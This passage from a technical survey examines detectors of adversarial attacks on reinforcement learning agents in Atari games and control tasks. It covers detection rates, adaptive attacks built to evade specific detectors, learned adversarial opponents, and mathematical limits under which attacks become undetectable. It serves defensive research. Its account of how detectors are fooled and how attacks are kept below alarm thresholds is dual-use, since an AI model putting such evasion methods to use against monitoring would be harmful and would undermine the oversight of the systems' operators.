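Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen note that Carlini-Wagner and Elastic Net attacks are harder to detect, but don't explain why. It is probably because these attacks stay close to the clean observation. If a detection score changes gradually as the observation moves, a short move can't change it by much. In the earlier two-number example, the nearest point where the agent's action flips is 0.1 away, while the attack moved the full 0.2 it was allowed. If the score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, it can change by up to 1.0 over the longer step but only 0.5 over the shorter one.

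The odds test struggles with smallest-change attacks for a related reason. It relies on noise partly undoing an attack's effect, and these attacks have little effect to undo. Suppose the policy prefers "up" to "down" by 0.5 in log-odds before an attack. A gradient-sign attack makes it prefer "down" by 6.0, whereas a smallest-change attack makes it prefer "down" by only 0.05. If noise reverses a tenth of the shift, the log-odds of "up" rise by 0.65 in the first case and 0.055 in the second. Using the earlier clean mean and standard deviation, both 0.05, the standardised changes are 12, which is easy to detect, and 0.1, which is typical of ordinary play.

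This account fits the overall order in the table. DeepFool also looks for a small change, but it treats the decision boundary as flat and may change the frame more than a full optimisation would. Its detection rates fall between those of the gradient-sign attacks and Carlini-Wagner. The account doesn't explain why, in Boxing, SO-INRD caught 95.1% of DeepFool frames but only 86.5% of Nesterov ones. A direct check would plot detection rate against the size of the change for all six attacks on the same frames. If attacks of equal size were detected equally often, size would explain the differences better than attack family.

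The harm from a barely successful attack depends on how the agent picks its actions. An agent that always takes the most probable action makes the same mistake whether the attack raises the wrong action's probability to 51% or 99%. An agent that samples its action from the probabilities will still choose correctly about half the time at 51%. Barely successful attacks, which are the hardest to detect, therefore do less damage per frame against an agent that samples.

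### How many alarms are real

On Seaquest under the Carlini-Wagner attack, SO-INRD has a reasonable-looking true positive rate of 0.723 at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the number of alarms an operator could expect in 1,000 frames at these rates.

| Attacked frames | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 361.5 | 5.0 | 99% |
| 50 | 36.2 | 9.5 | 79% |
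| 5 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0% |

An operator can reasonably treat each alarm as real if the attacker alters 50 frames, but if the attacker alters five, nearly three in four alarms are false. For 80% of alarms to be true with five altered frames, at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A threshold that strict, set on 10,000 clean frames, would depend on the nine highest scores, and it would also catch fewer attacks.

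Both detection and false positive rates rise when they are counted by episode, with one alarm enough to flag an episode. If errors are independent, the detector would catch at least one of five attacked frames 99.8% of the time, but it would also raise at least one false alarm in more than 99.9% of episodes with 1,000 clean frames. A per-episode detection rate is therefore meaningless without a per-episode false positive rate.

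A better rule raises an alarm for the episode only if it contains more than 18 flagged frames, which happens in fewer than 1% of clean episodes if errors are independent. An episode with 50 attacked frames has about 46 flagged frames, so the rule would almost always catch the attack. An episode with five attacked frames has about 14, and the rule would catch the attack only about 7% of the time. If those five frames come when a mistake would do the most harm, the frame-by-frame alarm is more useful despite its false alarms.

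### Newer attacks

The six attacks in the 2023 comparison compute each change from a single observation. AAT, a 2026 attack, makes each change depend on earlier changes. It uses a transformer, a network designed for sequences, to process recent observations, actions and changes over several lengths of time. It learns from 40,000 recorded games played under older attacks and random noise, then produces each change in about 1.6 milliseconds in Pong.

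*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the AAT attack, tests it against two detectors. EPS-AD is the diffusion-based detector described earlier, and Layer Regression (LR) detects attacks by how unevenly they disturb a network's layers. The paper runs both detectors on 1,000 altered observations from each attack. The table shows the share they flagged for AAT and three older attacks. Of the older attacks, EDGE computes its changes with the Carlini-Wagner method, and AdvRL-GAN uses a generative network trained by reinforcement learning.

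| Attack | EPS-AD, Pong | EPS-AD, Seaquest | EPS-AD, Qbert | LR, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| EDGE | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| AAT | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

LR flagged 39% of AAT's observations in Seaquest and 42% in Qbert. Both detectors therefore caught FGSM about twice as often as they caught AAT. In Pong, though, AdvRL-GAN evaded both slightly better than AAT, so the links between successive changes can't fully explain why some attacks evade detection better than others.

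These figures are weaker evidence than those of 2023 because they come without a false positive rate. Flagging 45% of attacked observations is useful if the detector flags only 1% of clean ones, but worthless if it flags clean ones just as often. Part of the gap between the two attacks may come from the size of their changes alone, since FGSM leaves visibly stronger noise than AAT in the paper's example images. According to the paper, weaker FGSM changes would be better hidden but less harmful.

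Although AAT's changes are small, they can sharply reduce an agent's return. When the attacker knew the weights of a DQN agent for Pong, AAT lowered its average return from 19.8 to −21.0, and FGSM lowered it to −20.3. When the attacker worked from a substitute policy instead, FGSM lowered the return only to 18.4, while AAT lowered it to −18.3.

EPS-AD and LR both examine one observation at a time, so their published detection rates don't show how AAT would fare against a detector that follows the sequence. AAT could do well against such a detector, because changes that resemble one another from step to step may cause only small prediction errors, as in the earlier calculation for a sensor offset. FGSM computes every change afresh, so it may cause larger errors than AAT.

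### Searching for the strongest attack

Even a long list of attacks can give a misleading result if the tester sets them up badly. *WMAttack* automates the choice of attack family, budget, number of optimisation steps and other settings. It starts with settings that worked on similar tasks and refines them according to the damage they do. It was tested on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, across 26 Atari games and 20 robot-control tasks.

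WMAttack did about twice as much damage as its competitors. On Atari, the average normalised loss of reward was 1.034, against 0.446 for randomly chosen settings and 0.497 for an automated search adapted from work on language models. On the control tasks, it was 0.682, against 0.352 and 0.319. All three methods had the same number of evaluations, but WMAttack took longer, at 106 minutes on Atari against 77 for the other automated search. It's less clear which part of the method accounts for its advantage. In a separate comparison on Atari, removing both of its main components lowered the loss only from 0.665 to 0.615.

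The strongest attack differed between the two sets of tasks, which is the most useful result for testing detectors. An iterated gradient attack was most often the strongest on Atari, while FAB, a smallest-change method, dominated on the control tasks. SO-INRD has the most trouble detecting smallest-change attacks, so its average over all attack families could overstate its performance on tasks where those attacks do the most damage. WMAttack included no detector, and SO-INRD has no published results on the kind of agents it attacked. A tester could still use WMAttack's search to find the most harmful attack on each task, then measure how often a detector with a frozen threshold catches it.

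### Harmful changes that nobody optimised

All of these attacks use an optimiser or a trained network to find the harmful change. Ordinary changes to an image can do as much damage, and they require no knowledge of the policy. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered brightness and contrast, blurred the image slightly, rotated it by a few degrees, shifted it by one or two pixels, changed its perspective and added compression artefacts.

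The table shows the damage in three of the five games, averaged over ten runs. A value of 1 means the agent's score fell to the game's fixed minimum, and 0 means no loss.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.982 | 0.451 | 0.995 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.913 | 1.0 |
| Blur | 0.979 | 0.635 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 0.985 | 0.865 | 1.0 |

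In Pong, a shift of at most two pixels made the agent lose every point. Korkmaz also used a standard estimate of human perception to measure how different the altered pictures look. Most of the ordinary changes looked smaller than the Carlini-Wagner change, but in BankHeist the blurred picture differed more from the original than the attacked one did. The settings also varied between games, with rotations from 1.4 to 5 degrees, so someone had to choose them, even if no optimiser was used.

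Robust training did not reliably help. Agents trained to resist attacks failed completely over a range of brightness changes that hardly affected ordinary agents. Robust training could help against blur. In BankHeist, one robustly trained agent lost 0.3% of its score under blur, while the ordinary agent lost 98%.

Korkmaz did not test any detector against these changes, so we have to judge their detectability from how the detectors work. The curvature test has no clear reason to respond to them, because its theory concerns observations found by searching near the original. A detector that looks for fine noise will not do well in general either, because Carlini-Wagner changes add fine detail, compression artefacts remove it, and brightness and perspective changes mostly affect the coarse structure.

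Detectors that rely on prediction may instead miss a change that stays the same from frame to frame. If the whole screen shifts by one pixel and stays there, the ball still moves at the same speed and bounces at the same angle, so a predictor may make one large error when the shift begins and only small ones afterwards. The closest tests of this are Mittag and colleagues' experiments with sensor faults, which did not include small rotations or changes in brightness.

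A detector that monitors the agent's actions might be best suited to these changes, since it can flag unusual play whatever the cause. But such detectors are slow, and Tekgul and Marchal tested theirs only on computed attacks.

A tester who includes ordinary changes also has to decide which of them should cause an alarm, and can do so by measuring the agent's return under each one. If dimmer lighting leaves the return unchanged, it belongs with the clean data, but if it makes the agent fail, the operator needs to know, whether or not anyone did it on purpose.

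### Opponents who play within the rules

Some attackers can't edit the agent's observations directly. By moving, a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records, but can't add noise to chosen pixels. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied such attackers in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between two simulated robots. They kept the victim's policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat it, without access to the victim's weights. The opponent trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim.

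In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time while lying contorted on the ground, without ever standing up.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner by fixing that part of its observation at a typical starting value. The partly blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the result, since a blocker that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of the time in the same game.

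Having many inputs may make an agent easier to attack, since Gleave and colleagues found humanoid robots more vulnerable than four-legged ones, which have fewer inputs. But Lim and Soh (2022) showed in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents are vulnerable even in simple settings where they have only a few inputs and see the complete state.

Further training has not removed the weakness. After Gleave and colleagues trained the victim against one adversary, it beat that adversary but lost to a new one trained in the same way. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its adversarial agents remained effective against simple retraining and two published defences, neither of which was a detector.

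Detection is difficult here because the observations are accurate. The blocker really is on the ground, and its movements follow the simulator's physics, so there is no perturbation to measure and no unaltered original to compare against. A curvature test has little to detect, since the adversary maximises its own chance of winning instead of searching near one observation. A model that predicts the next state might detect the opponent's odd behaviour, but only if it has learned how opponents normally move.

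The most promising signal for an attack-agnostic detector is in the victim network's internal activations. Gleave and colleagues recorded these over 20,000 time steps against a normal opponent and fitted a mixture of 20 normal distributions to them. Activations recorded against the adversary were much less likely under this model. A detector could therefore flag activations whose likelihood falls below a threshold set on normal games. However, the analysis was meant to explain why the attack works, and the difference in likelihood doesn't establish what share of attacks such a detector would catch at a given false positive rate.

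Testing such a detector would require unusual but harmless opponents, such as ones that move at random or not at all. A detector that flags them as often as it flags the adversary has learned only to recognise unfamiliar opponents, and would constantly raise false alarms in a game open to new players.

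## Tests by attackers who know the detector

The attacks in a fixed test list, like the six used in the 2023 Atari comparison, are not designed to evade detection. If one produces an observation with a normal detection score, it does so by chance. Such a test therefore doesn't measure how well a detector works against an attacker who is trying to evade it, and adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't fix this.

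Suppose there are 1,000 harmful ways to change a frame within the perturbation budget, and 990 of them give an abnormal score. If an attacker picks one at random, the detector catches it 99% of the time. An attacker who knows the detector can instead search for one of the ten changes it misses.

A detector-aware attack must alter the observation so that the policy chooses a worse action while the detector's score stays within the range of clean play. The detector fully protects an observation only if no change within the budget achieves both. A failed search for such a change doesn't prove that none exists.

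### How much the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested detectors of adversarial images against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. Another knows everything about it, including its weights. A third knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have its weights, and has to develop attacks on a copy trained the same way.

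Keeping the weights secret helped little. In one test on handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner split the training images evenly between the attacker and the defender. Attacks computed on the attacker's copy of the model still fooled the defended classifier 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) cite the cryptographic principle that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system. This principle suits SO-INRD, the curvature test, particularly well because the test has no trained weights of its own. Anyone who has the policy can compute the test's score and lacks only the designer's step size and threshold.

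### Ten image detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures. Six did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. All ten failed against an attacker who knew the detector. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and the other two made attacks noticeably harder only on simple data.

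One of the ten was the detector of Metzen and colleagues, which reads a classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner found it hard to train, so their copy may have been weaker than the original. Their best version caught 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks that did not account for the detector, but it also flagged 28% of clean images. An attack designed to evade the detector then defeated it completely, with changes that were 34% larger but still invisible.

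Another detector relied on the borders of the digit images, which are almost always black and which ordinary attacks brighten slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the borders unchanged, and the detector didn't work at all on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders. Much of a Pong screen also never changes, so a detector for agents could come to rely on those pixels in the same way.

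A third detector flagged images that produced unlikely activations in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images had *more* likely activations than the originals, even though the attacker wasn't trying to make them more likely. A detector built from Gleave and colleagues' analysis of activations might fail in the same way.

The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and measured how much the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first detector-aware attack. They traced this to an objective that was hard to optimise, changed it, and succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did force them to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, but these were still too small to see.

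### How the odds test failed

Roth and colleagues evaluated their odds test against an attacker who knew about it. Because the test adds noise, the attacker designed each change to work on average over many noisy copies of the image. The test still caught 71% to 81% of attacked images on three networks, while flagging 3% to 5% of clean ones.

Hosseini and colleagues showed that this was the wrong attack. Their attack makes the classifier's outputs, with and without noise, resemble its typical outputs for clean images. The table gives the odds test's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false positive rate, for four strengths of the noise the test adds.

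| Noise strength | Ordinary attack | Attack made to withstand noise | Attack that imitates clean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 77.6% | 0.0% |

The detector flagged the imitations less often than it flagged clean images. This is probably because the attack aims at the average clean output, while the outputs for real clean images vary around that average.

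Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why ordinary attacks had made the test look good. The test scores an image by how much noise reduces, on average, the classifier's lead for its chosen class. If noise reduces a clean image's lead from 8.0 to 7.5, the score is 0.5. A gradient-sign attack pushes the lead as high as it can, say to 20, and noise might reduce it to 12, for a score of 8. A smallest-change attack stops when the lead is just above zero, say 0.1, and noise might tip the image back to a lead of −2, for a score of 2.1. Both scores stand out because one attack made the lead very large and the other made it very small. The test can't distinguish an altered image from the clean one if noise also reduces its lead from 8.0 to 7.5.

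Tramèr and colleagues found such images too. Their first attempt reduced the detection rate from the claimed 71% to 17%, or to 10% for a version of the test that uses ten kinds of noise. Their final attack reduced it to zero. Because two teams broke the test separately, a mistake in one team's code is unlikely to explain the result.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the defence. They trained a small network to recognise the imitations from the classifier's outputs, and it caught 63% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. An attack that also targeted the new network reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of retraining against fresh attacks, the network caught only 2.9%.

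Retraining worked much better for Lapid and colleagues in 2024. Before retraining, their six detectors' average area under the ROC curve against a detector-aware attack was 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 on two other image datasets. Afterward, it was at least 0.98 on all three. The difference from Hosseini and colleagues' result may arise because these detectors take the whole image as input, whereas Hosseini and colleagues' network received only the classifier's outputs. But Lapid and colleagues tested the retrained detectors on the attack used in retraining and a closely related one, and a detector trained this way is no longer attack-agnostic.

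### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

By 2020 most designers of defences were running detector-aware tests or their equivalent. To check whether those tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, including both detectors and more robust classifiers. They broke or substantially weakened all thirteen, although nearly all had passed their own designers' tests against an attacker who knew the defence.

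The combined noise and gradient test of Yu and colleagues was one of them. Their own detector-aware attack optimized a sum of four goals, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one goal dominated the others. A much simpler search found attacked images that passed both halves of the test and reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

One defence that did not fail completely used a separate detector for each class, trained against attacks. Tramèr and colleagues expected it to be robust. They reduced its accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. They doubted that anyone could reduce it much further, because the defence was simple and longer searches barely changed the result.

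They conclude from these cases that a tester should choose an objective for which a better value always means a more successful attack, since otherwise the search can waste effort on changes that don't help. They also conclude that detector-aware attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. An automated search like WMAttack's, which tunes existing attacks to do the most damage, therefore can't replace a detector-aware test.

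### The curvature detector under attack

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested SO-INRD in 2023 with two attacks that used knowledge of the detector. The first made the policy's outputs match those for a clean observation where the agent prefers a different action, an approach that had already broken the odds test. The second added SO-INRD's score to the Carlini-Wagner objective to find a small, harmful change with a low score.

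The table gives SO-INRD's true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%, with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner results for comparison. There is no output-matching result for Pong.

| Game | Ordinary Carlini-Wagner | Output matching | Attack that targets the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.650 |
| RoadRunner | 0.988 | 0.863 | 0.849 |
| Alien | 0.945 | 0.902 | 0.445 |
| Seaquest | 0.723 | 0.955 | 0.381 |
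| Boxing | 0.856 | 0.988 | 0.710 |
| Pong | 0.850 | – | 0.712 |
| Robotank | 0.713 | 0.898 | 0.657 |

Output matching reduced the odds test's detection rate to between 0.6% and 1.6%, so it worked as well on agents as it had on images. SO-INRD's rate stayed at 86% or higher. But this is weak evidence that SO-INRD is robust, because the attack imitates the policy's outputs without controlling curvature. In Seaquest, Boxing and Robotank, SO-INRD detected output matching more often than it detected the ordinary attack, which includes no measures to evade detection. Tramèr and colleagues had warned against reusing an attack designed for a different defence.

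The attack on the score is the most informative test, and it weakened detection considerably. SO-INRD's average detection rate over the seven games fell from 0.855 to 0.629, and in Alien the share of attacked frames it missed rose from 5.5% to 55.5%. The average rate for FO-INRD, the version that uses random noise, fell from 0.549 to 0.326 against an attack adapted to it.

Even so, SO-INRD did far better than the odds test. Its worst result was in Seaquest, where it flagged attacked frames 38 times as often as clean ones. If 50 of 1,000 frames were attacked, it would flag about 29 frames, compared with 10 in a clean episode. The earlier rule of raising an alarm after more than 18 flagged frames would still catch this attack about 98% of the time if errors are independent. The rule would usually miss an attack on only ten frames.

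### A real trade-off or an unfinished search

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen think SO-INRD held up because making an attack harder to detect also makes it less harmful. As they tuned the attack to avoid detection, it changed the agent's action less often. They support this explanation with their proposition that searching for an adversarial observation close to the original tends to raise the curvature score.

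The proposition assumes that the attacker minimises only the loss and the distance from the original observation, so it doesn't cover an attacker who also minimises the detection score. If the attacker gives that score weight β, the same proof lowers the floor on the loss's curvature from −c to −(c + βμ), where μ is the score's largest curvature. (This extension is not in the paper, and it requires the score to have second derivatives.) Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen don't report μ, so the floor could be too low to separate attacked observations from clean ones. The evidence for a trade-off comes from the results of their search.

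Failing to find an attack that defeats a detector gives only an upper bound on the detector's strength. The 0.381 for Seaquest means some attack gets past SO-INRD at least 62% of the time, and a better attack might do so more often. Roth and colleagues' 71% was also an upper bound, and the true value turned out to be zero.

There are two reasons to think a better attack exists. The objective adds up harm, distance and detection score, and Tramèr and colleagues found that such sums are hard to optimise. It also rewards the lowest possible detection score, although SO-INRD raises an alarm for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. In the earlier calibration example, the normal range ran from −1.42 to −0.18. An attack that scored −1.60 would do better on the objective than one that scored −0.80, but only the first would trigger the alarm. It is unclear how often this happened.

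The search may also have been poorly guided. SO-INRD's score depends on the sign of a gradient, which jumps between −1 and +1, so Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen had to approximate how the score changes with the observation. They also tried a smoother approximation, which did much worse. Since the choice of approximation matters that much, an attack may fail to evade detection because of the search method rather than the detector.

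In their favour, the tests included a wide search over the attack's settings and allowed up to 30,000 optimisation steps. That is too many to run while altering frames during a live game, since at one millisecond per step each frame would take 30 seconds. But an attacker could train a network in advance to produce the changes quickly, as the AAT attack does, so the time limit isn't a reliable defence.

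Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also accepted only settings for the hidden attack that reduced its effect on the agent's performance by at most 10%. This keeps the comparison with the ordinary attack fair, but it excludes an attacker who would accept less damage per frame to stay hidden.

Over a long episode, an attacker could do more damage undetected by using a weaker attack that raises fewer alarms. As an invented example, suppose an attacker alters 200 of 1,000 frames and the detector has a false positive rate of 1%. One attack changes the action in 90% of the altered frames, and the detector catches 40% of them. This causes 180 wrong actions and about 88 alarms. A weaker attack changes the action in 45% and the detector catches 3%, which causes 90 wrong actions and about 14 alarms. That would usually pass for a clean episode. Nobody has shown that such an attack on SO-INRD exists. A graph of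 detection rate against lost return, without the 10% limit, would help show whether one does.

Long episodes also give the defender more data. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in its setting, a modified detector detects even an attacker who is active only some of the time with high probability. But the guarantee requires the agent to try every combination of state and action an ever-growing number of times, without limit, which can't happen in a game with as many possible screens as Pong.

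SO-INRD's designers ran these tests themselves, as Roth and colleagues and Yu and colleagues did for their own detectors. The results may still be correct, but designers have less reason than a rival to keep looking for a successful attack after one fails. A limited search in October 2026 found no independent detector-aware test of SO-INRD, or of any other detector for agents, from 2025 or 2026.

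The closest result is in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, which reports low detection rates for the AAT attack. The result comes from the attack's developers, who, unlike the detectors' designers, have an incentive to report low rates. The paper tests AAT's finished perturbations against two detectors, neither of which measures the curvature of the policy's loss.

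## Limits that hold for every detector

Two mathematical results apply to every detector, whereas no series of tests can cover every repair a designer might make to a detector that fails. The first result is statistical: no detector can distinguish play under attack from clean play if both produce the same observations and actions with the same probabilities, however much computing power it has. The second is computational: anyone with a detector that caught every harmful change up to a given size could use it to build a classifier that resists changes of half that size, though running the classifier would take an impractical amount of computing.

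### When attacked play looks like clean play

A detector computes its score from the data it receives, normally a record of the agent's observations and actions. Let P be the distribution of these records in clean play and Q their distribution under attack. If P and Q are the same, every score has the same distribution in both cases. The true positive rate then equals the false positive rate at every threshold, so the ROC curve is the diagonal. A better measure of curvature or a larger prediction network would not change this.

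If P and Q differ a little, the KL divergence between them limits how well any detector can do. It is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

summed over all possible records x. Reducing a record to "alarm" or "no alarm" can only lose information, so the divergence between the alarm rates can't exceed the divergence between the records. For a false positive rate f and a true positive rate t,

f ln(f/t) + (1 − f) ln[(1 − f)/(1 − t)] ≤ D(P‖Q).

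With a divergence of 0.01 and a false positive rate of 1%, for example, no detector can catch more than 3.1% of attacks.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, used this bound to define attacks that are hard or impossible to detect. (They describe zero divergence as forcing both error rates to one half. Strictly, it forces the false positive rate and the miss rate to add up to one, since a detector that never raises an alarm has rates of 0 and 1.)

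The final version of their paper, from 2024, contains an example small enough to check by hand. Each episode consists of one observation and one action, and the environment is in state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 2/3. The agent's average return is 1 without an attack and 1/6 under an attack that no detector can detect. Both figures follow if the right action earns 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B, and the wrong action earns nothing. The average return without an attack is then 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

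The attack always shows B when the true state is A. When the true state is B, it shows A half the time:

| True state | State shown | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Under the attack, the agent earns only 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. But it still sees A in a third of episodes and B in two thirds, exactly as in clean play, so even a million episodes of observations and actions would contain no evidence of the attack.

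The true rewards would reveal the attack at once, because their average falls by five sixths, so the example depends on the detector not receiving them. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has to work out its reward from its own observations, which the attacker controls. In Pong, for instance, the score is part of the screen image, so an attacker who can replace the image can falsify the score too. They use the term "reality feedback channel" for a channel that an attacker can't tamper with. A detector with access to one may catch an attack that it couldn't detect from the observations alone.

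### Why a hidden attack needs randomness

In a fully deterministic environment with a known starting state, no attack can be perfectly hidden. The first observation must be the starting state, because any other would never occur in clean play. After the agent acts, only one next state is possible, so the second observation must be that state, and the same holds for every later step. To produce only observation sequences that could occur in clean play, an attack would therefore have to show the agent the true state at every step.

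This argument assumes the detector has a perfect model of the environment. Real prediction networks make errors, and an attacker can hide changes within those errors even if the environment has no randomness. A more accurate network would leave less room for such changes, but the attack in the two-state example would escape even a detector with a perfect model.

The 2022 version of the paper lists three tests for whether a record comes from clean play. The observations must all be possible states, each must follow from the previous observation and action with the right probability, and earlier history must add no further information about what comes next. The history test catches patterns that a check of single transitions would miss. Suppose an enemy appears on the left or right at random at every step, and from the third step on, an attacker changes the observations so that the enemy always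 appears on the same side as two steps earlier. Over many episodes, an enemy on the right is still followed by one on the left half the time, so the step-by-step frequencies are correct. Only a detector that uses earlier observations would catch the repetition. PEDM, the dynamics-model detector described earlier, predicts each state from the one before it, so it could miss this kind of attack.

### Small traces add up

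An attacker can do more damage by accepting a small risk of detection. In the two-state example, showing the wrong state every time reduces the return to zero, but the agent sees A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. After 30 episodes, it would have seen A about 20 times instead of 10. The divergence is (1/3) ln 2, or about 0.23 per episode, although Franzmeyer and colleagues give about 0.11 in their experiment with this example.

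A more careful attacker could show A in 60% of the episodes where the true state is B, rather than 50%. This reduces the return from 0.167 to 0.133, and the divergence is only about 0.01. The agent sees A about 40 times in 100 episodes instead of 33, but in clean play that count typically varies by about 5 either way, so 100 episodes would provide some evidence of an attack but not conclusive evidence.

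Divergences from independent episodes add up, so an attack with a divergence of 0.01 per episode reaches a total of 1 after 100 episodes. The table applies this to a detector that examines the whole series at once with a false positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the true positive rate of the best possible detector when the evidence from each episode follows a normal distribution that the attack shifts slightly.

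| Episodes | Total divergence | Upper limit on the true positive rate | Best rate in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 13% | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 65% | 18% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The upper limit is far from tight in the middle rows, so a defender may need several times as many episodes as the limit implies. Building the best detector also requires knowing what kind of deviation to look for. But an attacker who leaves any trace in every episode will eventually give the defender enough evidence to detect the attack. To keep the total divergence at 1 over 10,000 episodes, the attacker has to reduce it to 0.0001 per episode.

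Evidence also accumulates within an episode. Although neighbouring steps aren't independent, the total divergence is the sum over steps of the average divergence of the next observation given everything before it. The agent's policy adds nothing to this sum, because it chooses actions from the observations in the same way whether or not they are false. An average of 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps, so long episodes are harder to attack without detection.

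### Hidden attacks on four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested hidden attacks on four simulated control tasks. CartPole and Pendulum are balancing tasks, and Hopper and HalfCheetah are the walking robots from earlier tests. The defence was PEDM with a CUSUM alarm rule, tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of clean episodes.

One of their attacks is perfectly hidden. It replaces the first observation with its mirror image, so a pole leaning left seems to lean right. The agent then sees a simulated episode that responds to its actions, and it balances the simulated pole while the real one falls. The attack is hidden because the starting states in these tasks are symmetric, so the false start is as likely as the true one, and everything after it follows the environment's normal rules.

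A second attack is learned by trial and error, like the learned adversaries described earlier, but with a penalty for observations that don't follow from the previous false observation and the agent's action. This constrained attack can change observations only within a budget of 0.2, after they are rescaled by their largest absolute value. The table shows the agent's average return under both attacks and under an ordinary learned adversary with the same budget. The share of episodes the detector flagged is in brackets. The robots' episodes lasted only 300 steps, so their returns aren't comparable with those in earlier tables.

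| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned adversary | Constrained attack | Perfectly hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 (3.1%) | −1644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged the perfectly hidden attack about as often as it flagged clean play, as the theory predicts. In CartPole the attack was almost as harmful as the ordinary adversary, but in Hopper, where it was much less harmful than in the other tasks, it did only 16% as much damage. The false observations formed a plausible episode other than the one the agent was in, and no optimiser chose them to be harmful.

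The constrained attack did at least 66% as much damage as the ordinary adversary in every task, and the detector almost never flagged it. With a smaller budget of 0.05, the detector flagged the ordinary adversary in 76% to 100% of episodes and the constrained attack in at most 1.5%.

These low rates are weaker evidence about other detectors. The constrained attack's penalty and PEDM's score measure nearly the same thing: how badly an observation fits the prediction from the previous step. Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the attack's limit in each task to the detector's sensitivity in that task. The result therefore tests one detector against an attacker who knows it. Unlike the perfectly hidden attack, the constrained attack changes the distribution of observations, so a different detector might still catch it.

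The HalfCheetah results are direct evidence of such a change. The detector flagged 3.1% of clean episodes but no episodes under the constrained attack, probably because the false observations were more predictable than real ones. An operator should expect about six alarms in 200 clean episodes, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 500. An alarm for unusually low scores, like the one in SO-INRD, might reveal the attack sooner.

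A perfectly hidden attack is also hard to carry out, because the attacker needs an accurate simulator and must be able to replace the entire observation. The budgets in most Atari tests are far too small to allow such a replacement. An attacker who may change each pixel by only 0.001 can't show the ball in a different place, so a false episode soon differs from the true one by more than the budget allows.

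### Whether people notice

Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to spot attacks in short video clips. The students first watched normal examples of CartPole and Pendulum, then judged whether each clip showed the same system. The clips included clean play, the constrained attack and the ordinary adversary. The CartPole clips also included an attack that searches for the smallest harmful change.

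The students judged 81% of the clips with the ordinary adversary to be suspicious, and 83% of those with the smallest-change attack. They judged 32% of the clips with the constrained attack to be suspicious, compared with 34% of the clips of clean play, a difference that was not statistically significant.

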